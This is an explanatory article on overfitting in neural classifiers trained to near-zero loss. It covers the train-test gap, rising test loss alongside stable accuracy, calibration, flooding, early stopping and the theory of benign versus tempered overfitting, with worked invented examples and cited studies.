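# Overfitting in Neural Classifiers Trained to Near-Zero Loss

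## Training accuracy, test accuracy and the gap between them

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. A neural classifier does this with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure repeatedly runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts the weights slightly so that the outputs agree better with the labels. One pass through all the training examples is called an epoch, and training may last for tens or hundreds of epochs.

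A modern network trained for enough epochs usually labels every training example correctly but does worse on new examples. People usually call this gap "overfitting", though they also use the word for other things.

To find out how a classifier does on new examples, practitioners split their labelled data into three parts. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to guide choices about training, such as how many epochs to run or which saved version of the network to keep. They should leave the test set untouched until they have made all those choices, then use it to estimate accuracy on new data. Practitioners don't always follow this split. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning says that the book's own experiments have no true test sets and that the accuracies it reports are validation accuracies.

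### Why the loss stays above zero

Accuracy is the share of examples that the classifier labels correctly, and error is the share it gets wrong. A tiny change to one weight almost never changes a predicted label, so accuracy usually stays the same and does not show which way to adjust the weight. Training therefore minimises a smoother quantity instead, the loss, which for classifiers is usually cross-entropy.

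The network computes a score for each class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* works through an image with scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, which become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The classifier picks the class with the highest score, which here is chicken. The cross-entropy loss on this image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. If the image shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is −log 0.10, or about 2.30. The training loss is the average of these losses over the training set.

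Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong classes (here 2.2 − 1.0 = 1.2, if the answer is chicken). A correct answer counts the same whether its probability is 0.69 or 0.99. A loss of exactly zero would require a probability of exactly one, which softmax cannot produce from finite scores because it gives every class a positive probability. The loss therefore stays above zero even when training accuracy is one. With ten classes, a correct answer can have a probability barely over 0.1, which gives a loss of nearly 2.3.

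The loss also keeps falling after the last training mistake has gone. Take the chicken image again and double all three scores. The loss drops from 0.37 to 0.11. Multiply the original scores by five and it drops to about 0.003. The answer is "chicken" every time. A network that already labels every training example correctly can push its training loss toward zero in just this way, by inflating its scores. This is why near-zero loss usually arrives well after interpolation, the point at which the network gives every training example its assigned label, right or wrong. (Inflated scores also make wrong answers on test examples more costly, which is one reason that test loss and test accuracy can move in different directions.)

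### What the gap measures

The train-test gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points. Since accuracy is 100% minus error, some rearranging gives:

gap = (100 − training error) − (100 − test error) = test error − training error

The gap is test error minus training error, so when a network has interpolated its training set and its training error is zero, the gap equals the test error. This is true of any classifier, not only neural networks. Dive into Deep Learning gives the same identity for the error on the whole population of possible examples, which is what a test set estimates.

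Once training accuracy reaches 100%, the gap between training and test accuracy equals the test error, so it adds no information. Any two interpolating networks with 91% test accuracy have the same 9-point gap, however differently they reached it. Warning that such a network has a 9-point gap is therefore equivalent to reporting a 9% test error, although it sounds more worrying.

Before interpolation the gap does carry separate information, but that information is easy to misread. Here is an invented example, a single network at two moments in its training:

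| | Epoch 20 | Epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 92% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 88% | 91% |
| Gap | 4 points | 9 points |
| Test error | 12% | 9% |

The gap has more than doubled, and the classifier has improved. On a test set of 1,000 images it now makes 90 mistakes where it used to make 120. The gap grew because training accuracy rose by eight points while test accuracy rose by only three. Anyone who chose between the two versions by the smaller gap would keep the worse one. (The extreme case is a program that answers "cat" to everything. Its gap is close to zero, and it is useless.)

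Suppose that by epoch 400 training accuracy is still 100% and test accuracy has fallen to 90%. The gap has widened again, from nine points to ten, and this time the classifier has got worse. A widening gap can accompany better or worse performance on new data while training accuracy is still rising, but once training accuracy stays at 100%, the gap can only widen if test error rises.

Test error is an estimate of the true error, and it is less precise when the test set is small. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* calculates that about 10,000 test examples are enough to measure the true error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, even in the worst case, when the error rate is near one half. For an error of 9%, the same formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.3 points with 10,000 examples and about 2 points with 200. So the hypothetical improvement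 from 88% to 91% would be reliable with 10,000 test examples but could easily be luck with 200. The calculation also assumes that the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. If they don't, the gap reflects both the fit to the training set and the change in data.

### Three things called overfitting

Some authors use "overfitting" to mean only a large gap between training and test performance. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* says that a model overfits when it fits its training data much better than its test data. By that definition, every interpolating network with a sizeable test error overfits, even the best one available. The textbook doesn't seem to treat this as a problem. Its introductory chapter says overfitting "is not always a bad thing", because the best deep networks often do far better on training data than on held-out data,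 and the error on new examples is usually what matters.

Others use "overfitting" to mean that the test score gets worse as training continues. *Forget Me Not* (2025) calls this the textbook definition, in which training accuracy rises while generalization falls. The paper counts overfitting at an earlier epoch if test accuracy was at least as high then as at the last epoch. Read literally, this criterion would include a flat curve, though the paper apparently means a decline. It treats this kind of overfitting as absent from modern networks on standard datasets without wrong labels, but finds that those networks still forget parts of the test data, getting examples right at one epoch and wrong later. Test accuracy can stay steady despite this forgetting if the networks learn to classify an equal number of other test examples correctly.

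A test score can also look too good because researchers have used the same test set repeatedly and kept whatever did well on it. *Dive into Deep Learning* calls this adaptive overfitting, and *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes the habit that causes it as common. The problem is how people choose and report a classifier, and the network's weights may be good.

In the invented example, the network at epoch 200 overfits if overfitting means a large gap between training and test accuracy, but not if it means worsening test accuracy, which rose from 88% to 91%. The table does not show whether anyone chose epoch 200 by looking at the test set, so we cannot tell whether reuse inflated the network's score.

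*What is overfitting?* (2021), a short philosophical abstract, argues that mixing definitions of overfitting creates apparent puzzles. It separates the gap between training and test error from another idea, that a model overfits when a simpler one would generalize better. Researchers have found it surprising that a model can fit noisy training labels exactly and still predict well. According to the abstract, this is surprising only to someone who already expects simpler models to generalize better, since a gap between training and test error is not surprising by itself.

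### The U-shaped curve and early stopping

In the classical account of training, a growing gap between training and test accuracy accompanies falling test accuracy. Training error falls throughout, while error on held-out examples follows a U-shaped curve, falling at first and then rising. The usual explanation is that the classifier first learns patterns that hold in the whole population, then fits accidents of the particular sample. The classical remedy is therefore to stop training when held-out error is lowest.

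In the basic method Prechelt describes in *Early Stopping*, the experimenter sets aside part of the training data, perhaps a third, as a validation set, then trains on the rest and measures the validation error every few epochs. Training stops as soon as that error is higher than at the previous check, and the experimenter keeps the weights from the previous check.

Prechelt then shows why the recipe is too simple. One real validation curve, from a small network trained on a dataset about glass, has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400. The lowest is at epoch 205, but the basic recipe would have stopped at an early one. Compared with stopping soon after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, training to epoch 400 took about seven times as long and improved the best validation error by only 1.1%.

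Slower rules let training continue after some bad checks. One of Prechelt's stops training only when the validation error exceeds its lowest value so far by a chosen percentage, and another stops it after several successive rises. With any of these rules, the practitioner keeps the weights with the lowest validation error, so the extra epochs take time but don't worsen the result. Across 1,296 training runs on 12 problems, slower rules improved generalization by about 4% on average and took about four times as long. The networks were small, with at most two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and the datasets had 214 to 7,200 examples, so the percentages may not carry over to modern networks. Still, the runs show that even in the setting where the U-shaped curve was standard teaching, the real curves were jagged and missing the exact minimum often did little harm.

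In a theoretical analysis of networks that could represent the true relationship, Amari, Murata and colleagues (1995) found that early stopping helps with smaller samples but gains little with very large ones, even when the ideal stopping time is known. Current textbook advice depends more on the labels. According to Dive into Deep Learning, early stopping tends to bring no significant improvement when the classes are truly separable and the labels are clean, but it is crucial when the labels are noisy.

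### An early doubt

*Lessons in Neural Network Training* (Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi, 1997) showed that networks larger than a task requires could do better on new data than smaller ones, even with more weights than training examples. A common belief at the time was that such networks would overfit. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi generated data from a "teacher" network with random weights and ten hidden units (the intermediate nodes of the network), so they knew the best possible answer. They then trained "student" networks with 10 to 50 hidden units, ten times for each size, without early stopping or any other safeguard beyond a fixed number of updates. Ten hidden units were enough in principle to reproduce the teacher perfectly, but on average the students with 30 or 40 did best on new data, depending on the number of training points. With 200 training points, even the smallest students had more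 weights than examples.

A face-recognition test showed the same pattern on real data. The training set had 50 photographs, five each of ten people. The largest of the five networks tried had 18,210 weights, or 364 per photograph. It had the lowest training error and the lowest test error.

In perhaps their most instructive experiment, Lawrence and colleagues fitted both polynomials and neural networks to 21 noisy points from a smooth curve. A polynomial of order 20 passed close to the points but swung wildly between them, as the classical account predicts. A network with 50 hidden units and 151 weights stayed reasonably smooth. They suggested that backpropagation, the usual training method, which works out how each weight affects the error and adjusts the weights accordingly, may favour smooth solutions. But with only six points, even a network with three hidden units overfitted.

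In *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles reported that networks with excess capacity generalize well when trained with backpropagation and early stopping. They also found that overfitting can vary considerably between regions of the same model. This is consistent with the later finding that a network can forget some test examples without its overall accuracy falling.

The 1997 result is weak evidence about long training because, as Lawrence and colleagues acknowledged, none of their student networks reached the zero training error that was theoretically possible. They wrote that if the ten-unit networks had reached it, adding units should have made the results worse. They also expected overfitting in the face task if the networks were large enough and training was "successful" enough. Modern classifiers routinely reach zero training error. Dive into Deep Learning reports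 that, even after a perfect fit, adding layers or units or training for more epochs can often further reduce the error on new data.

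## Why test loss can rise while test accuracy holds

Once a network labels every training example correctly, further training lowers the training loss largely by making the network's output scores larger. Larger scores tend to raise the loss on examples the network gets wrong. A test set usually contains some of these examples, and their losses can raise the average test loss even if no predicted label changes.

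### What gradient descent does after the last training mistake

Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Its late behaviour is easiest to follow in a linear classifier with two classes. Such a classifier multiplies each number in the input x by a weight, adds up the results, and picks a class by the sign of the sum, w·x. If the label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the margin of an example is m = y(w·x), which is positive when the answer is right. Cross-entropy for two classes then becomes the logistic loss:

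loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

The slope of this function is −1/(1 + e^m), which is negative for every m, so a larger margin always means a lower loss. If the weights separate the training data, every training margin is positive, and scaling up the weights lowers the loss on every training example. No finite set of weights therefore gives the lowest loss, and gradient descent keeps making the weights larger.

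The direction of the weights also changes. A training example with margin m contributes to each update in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), which is about 0.0067 for a margin of 5 and 0.000045 for a margin of 10, a ratio of about 150. Late in training, the few examples closest to the boundary therefore determine nearly all of each update, and the boundary slowly moves away from them.

In a rough calculation with a single example and small steps, the margin m grows by about e^(−m) per step, so m ≈ log t after t steps. The loss is about e^(−m) when m is large, so it falls roughly as 1/t.

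Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this pattern holds for any training set that a linear classifier can separate, from any starting weights, if the steps are small enough. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. It points in the direction of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. So the norm (length) of the weight vector grows like log t and the training loss falls like 1/t, but its direction approaches the maximum-margin direction at a rate of only 1/log t.

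Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, 1/t shrinks a thousandfold while 1/log t only halves. Halving 1/log t again would take until step 1 trillion, and rounding errors may interfere well before then. Soudry and colleagues concluded that the boundary may still be improving when the training loss is already tiny, which would help explain why training past zero error often helps.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the maximum-margin boundary is a good one for new data, though. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied linear classifiers with at least as many independent input features as training examples, on data whose labels are partly random. For a broad class of such problems, any classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many examples to get close to the best possible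 error. Gradient descent stopped at the right moment needs only polynomially many. (Finding their "right moment" requires knowing the true relationship, so the result shows what early stopping could achieve and isn't a recipe.)

### The same labels at five times the scale

The theorem implies that if the maximum-margin boundary misclassifies even one test example, the test loss must eventually grow at least as fast as log t, because the loss on a misclassified example is roughly proportional to the size of the scores.

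Take an invented test set of 100 examples, 90 with a margin of +2 and 10 with a margin of −1, and multiply all the scores by the same factor:

| Scores multiplied by | Loss on each right answer | Loss on each wrong answer | Mean loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 | 1.31 | 0.25 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.018 | 2.13 | 0.23 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.002 | 3.05 | 0.31 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 5.01 | 0.50 | 90% |

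Doubling the scores lowers the loss by about 0.11 on each of the 90 right answers and raises it by about 0.81 on each of the 10 wrong ones, so the mean falls slightly. Beyond a factor of two, the loss on the right answers is already close to zero, while the loss on each wrong answer rises by about one for each unit increase in the factor. The mean is lowest, at about 0.21, when the factor is roughly 1.5. At a factor of five, the mean loss is double its starting value and almost all of it comes from the 10 wrong answers, but the classifier's predictions are unchanged.

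### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not cover a deep network whose layers all change together, because the inputs to the last layer keep changing while its weights grow. Soudry and colleagues extended it to more than two classes, and to the last layer of a deep network if that layer's inputs stop changing and are linearly separable. Late in training, those inputs often do settle into a regular pattern, called neural collapse. The training method also matters. On a toy dataset, the popular method Adam reached zero training error but ended at a different boundary from plain gradient descent.

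For deep networks the evidence is therefore experimental. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They used no early stopping and no penalty on large weights:

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
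| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

From epoch 50 to epoch 4000, the validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell by 3.5 points. Stopping at the lowest validation loss in the table would have meant keeping the least accurate network.

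The table is weaker evidence that very long training keeps helping. Nearly all of the improvement came by epoch 400. The next 3,600 epochs lowered the error by 0.2 points, or one image in 500, which could easily be luck in a single run. The results also match the linear theory only loosely. The norm grows slowly, roughly doubling over an eightyfold increase in epochs, but the training loss falls considerably faster than 1/t.

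### A small minority of examples

A common explanation for rising validation loss is that more examples become borderline, with the correct class scoring only slightly above the others. Venter, Theunissen and Davel (2021), in *Pre-interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks*, tested this by measuring each validation example's loss separately. They first trained 95 small networks, with between 7 and 2,000 hidden units, on 5,000 handwritten digits until each had interpolated. In the smallest networks, validation loss rose after its minimum and accuracy fell, as the classical account predicts. In larger networks, validation loss and accuracy tended to rise together, even before training accuracy had reached 100%.

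In four networks examined closely, the loss fell on the great majority of validation examples and climbed to extreme values on a few. Examples with extreme losses at the end had usually been outliers for most of training, while most examples were never outliers. Some weights grew over the same period, which fits the account of inflating scores, although the timing alone doesn't prove the cause. The effect was strongest with large networks, small training sets and the harder of the two datasets. All the networks were simple, and the images showed only digits and clothing.

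Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, found a similar split in a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. Mean test loss rose markedly after epoch 150, when they cut the step size tenfold. The loss on correctly classified test images kept falling, so the whole rise came from misclassified images.

Language models can show the same divergence. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes conventional language models whose validation loss rose while their scores on multiple-choice tests continued to improve. These tests depend only on the differences between the model's losses on the options, and the gap between right and wrong options kept widening.

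But a rising loss isn't always harmless. In *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), validation loss reached its low around epochs 4 to 6 and then rose to 1.13, while validation accuracy fell from 74.8% at epoch 6 to 73.6% at epoch 9. Distinguishing this case from the 4,000-epoch run requires looking at accuracy as well as the loss curve.

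### Overconfidence and calibration

Inflating the scores makes the probabilities worse, whether or not the predicted labels change. A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it picks. A calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the examples where its confidence is 0.8, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. In the invented test set, multiplying the scores by five puts every confidence above 0.99 but leaves accuracy at 90%, so the ECE is about 10 percentage points.

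Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the accurate image networks of the time were overconfident, typically with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4% and 10%. A 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 reached 16.5%. In one CIFAR-100 run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test loss rose. Calibration tended to be worse in deeper and wider networks and with a weaker penalty on large weights, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that these factors caused it.

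Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number T, the temperature, chosen to minimise the loss on a validation set. The highest score stays the highest, so no predicted label changes. In the last row of the invented example, a temperature of about 3.3 would bring the mean loss from 0.50 back down to 0.21. On the 110-layer ResNet, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Such a large improvement from rescaling alone suggests that most of the miscalibration came from the scale of the scores, as one would expect if training had mainly inflated them. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) found that the best temperature rose over the epochs on a version of CIFAR-10 with many wrong labels.

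*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models and found that several recent families were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Within one family, however, models with longer pretraining (training on a large general dataset before the task itself) were more accurate but less well calibrated.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three recent kinds of network were underconfident on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of them, ConvNeXt, had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 9.4%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.6%. The networks had extensive pretraining and strong regularisation (measures that limit overfitting), either of which could plausibly keep scores from growing too large. Label smoothing, a form of regularisation, sets the target probability for the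 labelled class slightly below one, so raising that class's score beyond a certain margin over the others increases the training loss. Accurate networks therefore need not be overconfident, and overconfidence seems to depend on how they are trained.

Temperature scaling also depends on validation data that resemble the data the classifier is used on. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026), label-smoothed networks were underconfident on the validation scans, where they were 98–99% accurate, so the fitted temperatures raised their confidence. This reduced the ECE in eight of nine runs, but the test scans were harder, and the test loss stayed the same or rose slightly. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling could make calibration worse on heavily corrupted images.

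### Flooding

If the last stretch of training mostly inflates the scores, one could simply prevent the training loss from getting that low. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, did this with a method they called flooding. They chose a small positive number b, the flood level, and replaced the training loss J with

|J − b| + b

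While J is above b, this equals J and training proceeds as usual. When J falls below b, the slope changes sign and the next update raises the loss. The training loss then hovers around b for the rest of training. The change takes one line of code.

A network can still fit every training label under flooding. A loss of 0.05, for example, corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 for the correct class, which is high enough to classify the example correctly. Ishida and colleagues chose the flood level b by validation accuracy, and training error was often still zero at that level.

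Flooding raised test accuracy most on small artificial datasets with flipped labels. In a two-class problem with 100 training examples and 10% of labels flipped, test accuracy after 500 epochs was 78.4% without flooding and 83.6% with it. Early stopping alone reached 81.1%, about half of the gain. The effect was smaller on standard image datasets without added label errors. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 88.05% to 89.61% when training also used randomly cropped and flipped images and a shrinking step size. Without those additions, it fell from 75.38% to 75.31% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.00% to 45.83% on CIFAR-100. In one setup the best flood level was zero, meaning no flooding. The image results include no measure of spread between runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

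Ishida and colleagues suggested that a network whose training loss hovers around the flood level drifts into a region where small changes to the weights affect the loss less, and that networks in such regions generalize better. Their plots are consistent with this but don't isolate it as the cause. The accuracy figures show that a network doesn't need near-zero training loss to classify well, and that pushing for it sometimes lowers accuracy, mostly where some labels are wrong.

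Later work has concentrated on a flaw in the rule, which is that each update depends only on the average loss of a small batch of training examples. Suppose the flood level b is 0.05 and a batch has nine examples with a loss of 0.001 and one with a loss of 0.4. The average is 0.041, so the update raises the batch loss even though the network has yet to fit the tenth example properly. *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification* (2025) describes iFlooding, a variant that applies the rule to each example before averaging. The paper also extends flooding to datasets in which some classes are much rarer than others. *AdaFlood* (Bae, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) gives each example its own flood level according to its difficulty, and reports that this worked on text, images, event sequences and tabular data.

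### Which decisions need loss and which need accuracy

Someone who needs only the predicted labels, for example to sort photographs into folders, should choose between versions of a network by validation accuracy. For that use, a rising validation loss is only a reason to check the accuracy.

Anyone who will act on the predicted probabilities needs to know the test loss as well as the accuracy. Suppose a hospital sends every prediction with a confidence below 0.8 to a doctor. In the invented test set at its original scale, the 90 right answers have a confidence of 0.88 and the 10 wrong ones 0.73, so the doctor sees exactly the ten mistakes. At five times the scale, the wrong answers have a confidence of 0.993 and the doctor sees none of them, although accuracy is still 90%. The loss also matters for any other decision that weighs the chance of an error against the harm it would do.

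Mukhoti and colleagues found that stopping training at the best validation ECE gave a significantly higher test error. A user who needs calibrated probabilities can avoid this higher error by training longer, because the scale of the outputs is easy to correct afterward. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss into calibration error, which the best possible adjustment of the finished probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which remains because the outputs don't fully separate the classes. The two errors reach their minimums at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest raw loss is a compromise that minimizes neither.

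They recommend measuring validation loss after temperature scaling at every epoch, keeping the epoch with the lowest value, and applying the temperature at the end. Across two image networks and three datasets, with ten runs of each, this gave a lower test loss than choosing the epoch by raw loss and scaling afterwards. It also gave low loss more consistently than choosing by validation accuracy. On tabular data, it often improved accuracy over stopping at the lowest raw loss, though the results were noisier on small datasets.

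## What theory says about fitting every training label

Training sets usually contain some wrong labels, and a network that fits every training label reproduces the wrong ones too. How much this hurts accuracy on new examples depends on how widely each wrong label changes the network's answers. A mislabelled photograph does negligible harm if it changes the answer only for itself and near-copies, but accuracy drops if it changes the answer for a wider range of similar photographs.

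Theorists measure the harm by excess error, which is a classifier's error minus the error of the best possible classifier on the same data. They subtract the second error because mistakes in the test labels make even a perfect classifier look wrong some of the time.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, asked what happens to the excess error as the number of training examples n grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the excess error shrinks to zero, so that fitting the wrong labels costs nothing in the end. It is tempered if the excess error settles at a positive level but the classifier still beats guessing. It is catastrophic if the classifier ends up no better than guessing, which with K equally common classes means an error of 1 − 1/K, or 90% for ten classes. (In regression, where the target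 is a number, catastrophic means that the error grows without bound.)

The terms describe a training method on a given kind of data. A single trained network isn't enough to tell which term applies, because it has one training set of one size. In curve fitting, using a polynomial of high enough degree to pass through every noisy point is catastrophic, much like the order-20 polynomial that swung wildly in Lawrence and colleagues' experiment, while joining neighbouring points with straight lines is tempered.

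### Nearest neighbours with 10% of labels flipped

The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. It fits every training label, because the training example most similar to a training input is that input itself. Suppose an ideal classifier could tell two classes apart perfectly, and someone flips 10% of the training labels at random. With ample data, the nearest neighbour of a new input almost always belongs to the same true class, so the rule goes wrong only when that neighbour has a flipped label, which happens about 10% of the time.

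Now suppose the test labels come from the same careless source, with 10% of them flipped too. The rule disagrees with a test label when exactly one of the two labels is wrong:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

If the rule's prediction and the test label are both wrong, they agree, and the mistake counts as correct. A perfect classifier disagrees with every flipped test label, so it scores only 90% when 10% of the labels are flipped.

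| Error with ample data | Clean test labels | Test labels with 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier | 0% | 10% |
| Nearest neighbour | 10% | 18% |
| Majority vote of the 11 nearest | 0.03% | 10.0% |

The nearest-neighbour rule has 100% training accuracy, so its train-test gap equals its test error, which is 18 points on the noisy test labels. Ten of those points come from noise in the test labels, which no classifier could avoid, and the other eight are excess error. On clean test labels, the same classifier has a gap of 10 points, all of it excess error.

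Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that, with enough data, the nearest-neighbour rule has at most twice the best possible error (cited in Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026, *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*). The overfitting here is tempered because the 18% error is just within that limit but more data won't lower it.

Voting among several neighbours lowers the error caused by flipped labels. A majority of the 11 nearest neighbours is wrong only if at least six of them have flipped labels. But the vote no longer fits every training label, because a mislabelled example's neighbours usually outvote it. A rule can fit every label and still average out the noise by weighting many neighbours by closeness, with weights that grow without bound as the distance shrinks to zero. At a training input, that input's own label outweighs all the others, but a short distance away the prediction depends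 on the average over many neighbours. The resulting function has a narrow spike at every wrong label. Mallinar and colleagues give this kind of smoothing as an example of benign overfitting.

Neural networks seem to behave more like the plain nearest-neighbour rule. Mallinar and colleagues flipped various shares of the training labels on CIFAR-10 photographs sorted into animals and vehicles, then trained an image network until it fit every label. As the training set grew, test error levelled off above zero, at a value that rose by roughly one point for each extra point of flipped labels, as it does for the nearest-neighbour rule on clean test labels. When they stopped training early on a task with two digits, test error headed toward zero despite the wrong labels. The datasets were moderate in size and the limit is extrapolated from the curves, so other tasks may turn out differently.

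### Hiding noise in weak directions

Linear regression is the setting in which mathematicians understand benign overfitting best. The model predicts a number from an input x by the sum w·x, and the error is the squared difference from the true value. With more weights than training examples, infinitely many weight vectors usually fit every training label exactly. The standard choice is the shortest of them, the minimum-norm interpolator:

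ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

The rows of X are the training inputs, and y contains their labels. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) notes that gradient descent started from zero converges to this solution.

An invented example shows how a model can fit label noise using input directions unrelated to the true answer. The inputs have one strong direction with variance 1, which determines the true answer, and 10,000 weak directions with variance 0.0001 each, which are unrelated to it. There are 100 training examples. With so many weak directions, the weak parts of any two examples (their components along those directions) are almost perpendicular. The model can therefore fit an error e in one label by adding a multiple of that example's weak part to the weights, which barely changes its predictions on the other 99.

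The weak part of an example has a squared length of about 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, so the correction is about e times that weak part. A new input's weak part is almost perpendicular to the correction, so the correction changes the prediction by an amount with variance of only 0.0001e². Over 100 examples, this variance adds up to about 1% of the noise variance. Estimating the strong direction from 100 noisy labels adds roughly another 1%, as it would in any regression. So the model reproduces every noisy label exactly, and the noise increases its expected squared error on new inputs by about 2% of the noise variance.

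Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, found the general conditions for this. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Two "effective ranks" measure how many directions are left after removing the k strongest:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. If a few directions dominate, both are smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. It separates the strong directions from the weak ones that can hide noise. Bartlett and colleagues call the inputs benign if three ratios vanish as n grows:

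r₀/n → 0,  k*/n → 0,  n/R_{k*} → 0

The condition on r₀ limits the total variance of the inputs, measured in units of the strongest direction. If it fails, the weak directions can absorb the signal as well as the noise. The condition on k* requires far fewer strong directions than examples, and the one on R_{k*} requires far more weak directions than examples. In the invented example, the three ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. Up to constant factors, the noise adds its variance times (k*/n + n/R_{k*}) to the error. Bartlett and colleagues proved that this is also a lower bound, so the conditions on k* and R_{k*} are necessary.

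For a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions, a small change in how fast the variances fall can break the conditions. They hold when the variances fall like 1/(k log²k) but not when they fall like 1/k^1.01. The conditions are much easier to meet when the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than n.

Narrowly missing the conditions can add only a little error, though. Mallinar and colleagues calculated that when the variances fall like 1/k^α, with α above 1, the error settles at α times the noise variance. At α = 1.01, the overfitting is tempered, but the error is only 1% above the best possible. Overfitting seems to become catastrophic when the variances fall faster than any such power. The calculation relies on approximations from statistical physics, which matched their simulations.

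These results also depend on how length is measured. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* reports that with non-Euclidean measures, overfitting can be benign for Gaussian inputs but not for others, or the reverse.

### From regression to classification

For classifiers, the natural counterpart of the minimum-norm interpolator is the maximum-margin separator, which gradient descent approaches on separable data. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, extended a result by Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik on inputs that form two clusters in p dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with a share η of the labels flipped. If the clusters are equally spread in every direction, the separator's error exceeds η by at most a constant times

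ηn/p + 1/‖μ‖² + p/(n‖μ‖⁴)

A perfect classifier has an error of η on equally noisy labels, so overfitting is benign when all three terms vanish. With 10% of labels flipped, the separator would then approach an error of 10%, while the nearest-neighbour rule stays at 18%. The first term is small when there are many more dimensions than examples, which again leaves room to fit the noise with little effect on other predictions. The other two are small when the clusters are far enough apart.

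Even for the best-behaved clusters the theorem covers, the number of dimensions p must grow at least as fast as n³, where n is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, that would mean roughly a billion dimensions. Kondo stresses that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so fewer dimensions may be enough.

Classification is more forgiving than regression in one respect, because only the sign of the output matters. If interpolation shrinks the useful part of the output to a tenth of its proper size, regression fails, but a classifier can still do well if the contamination from irrelevant directions is much smaller than the remaining signal. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (Liu and Xia, 2026) describes classification in terms of this balance and constructs inputs for which interpolation is benign for classification but not for regression.

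### When the dimension stays fixed

The results are different when the number of dimensions d stays fixed as the training set grows. Karhadkar and colleagues studied functions that fit noisy labels exactly and are nearly as smooth as possible while doing so. They measured smoothness by a Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of a function and its derivatives up to some order. For a range of such orders, they proved that with high probability every one of these functions has excess error above a fixed positive constant, however large the training set.

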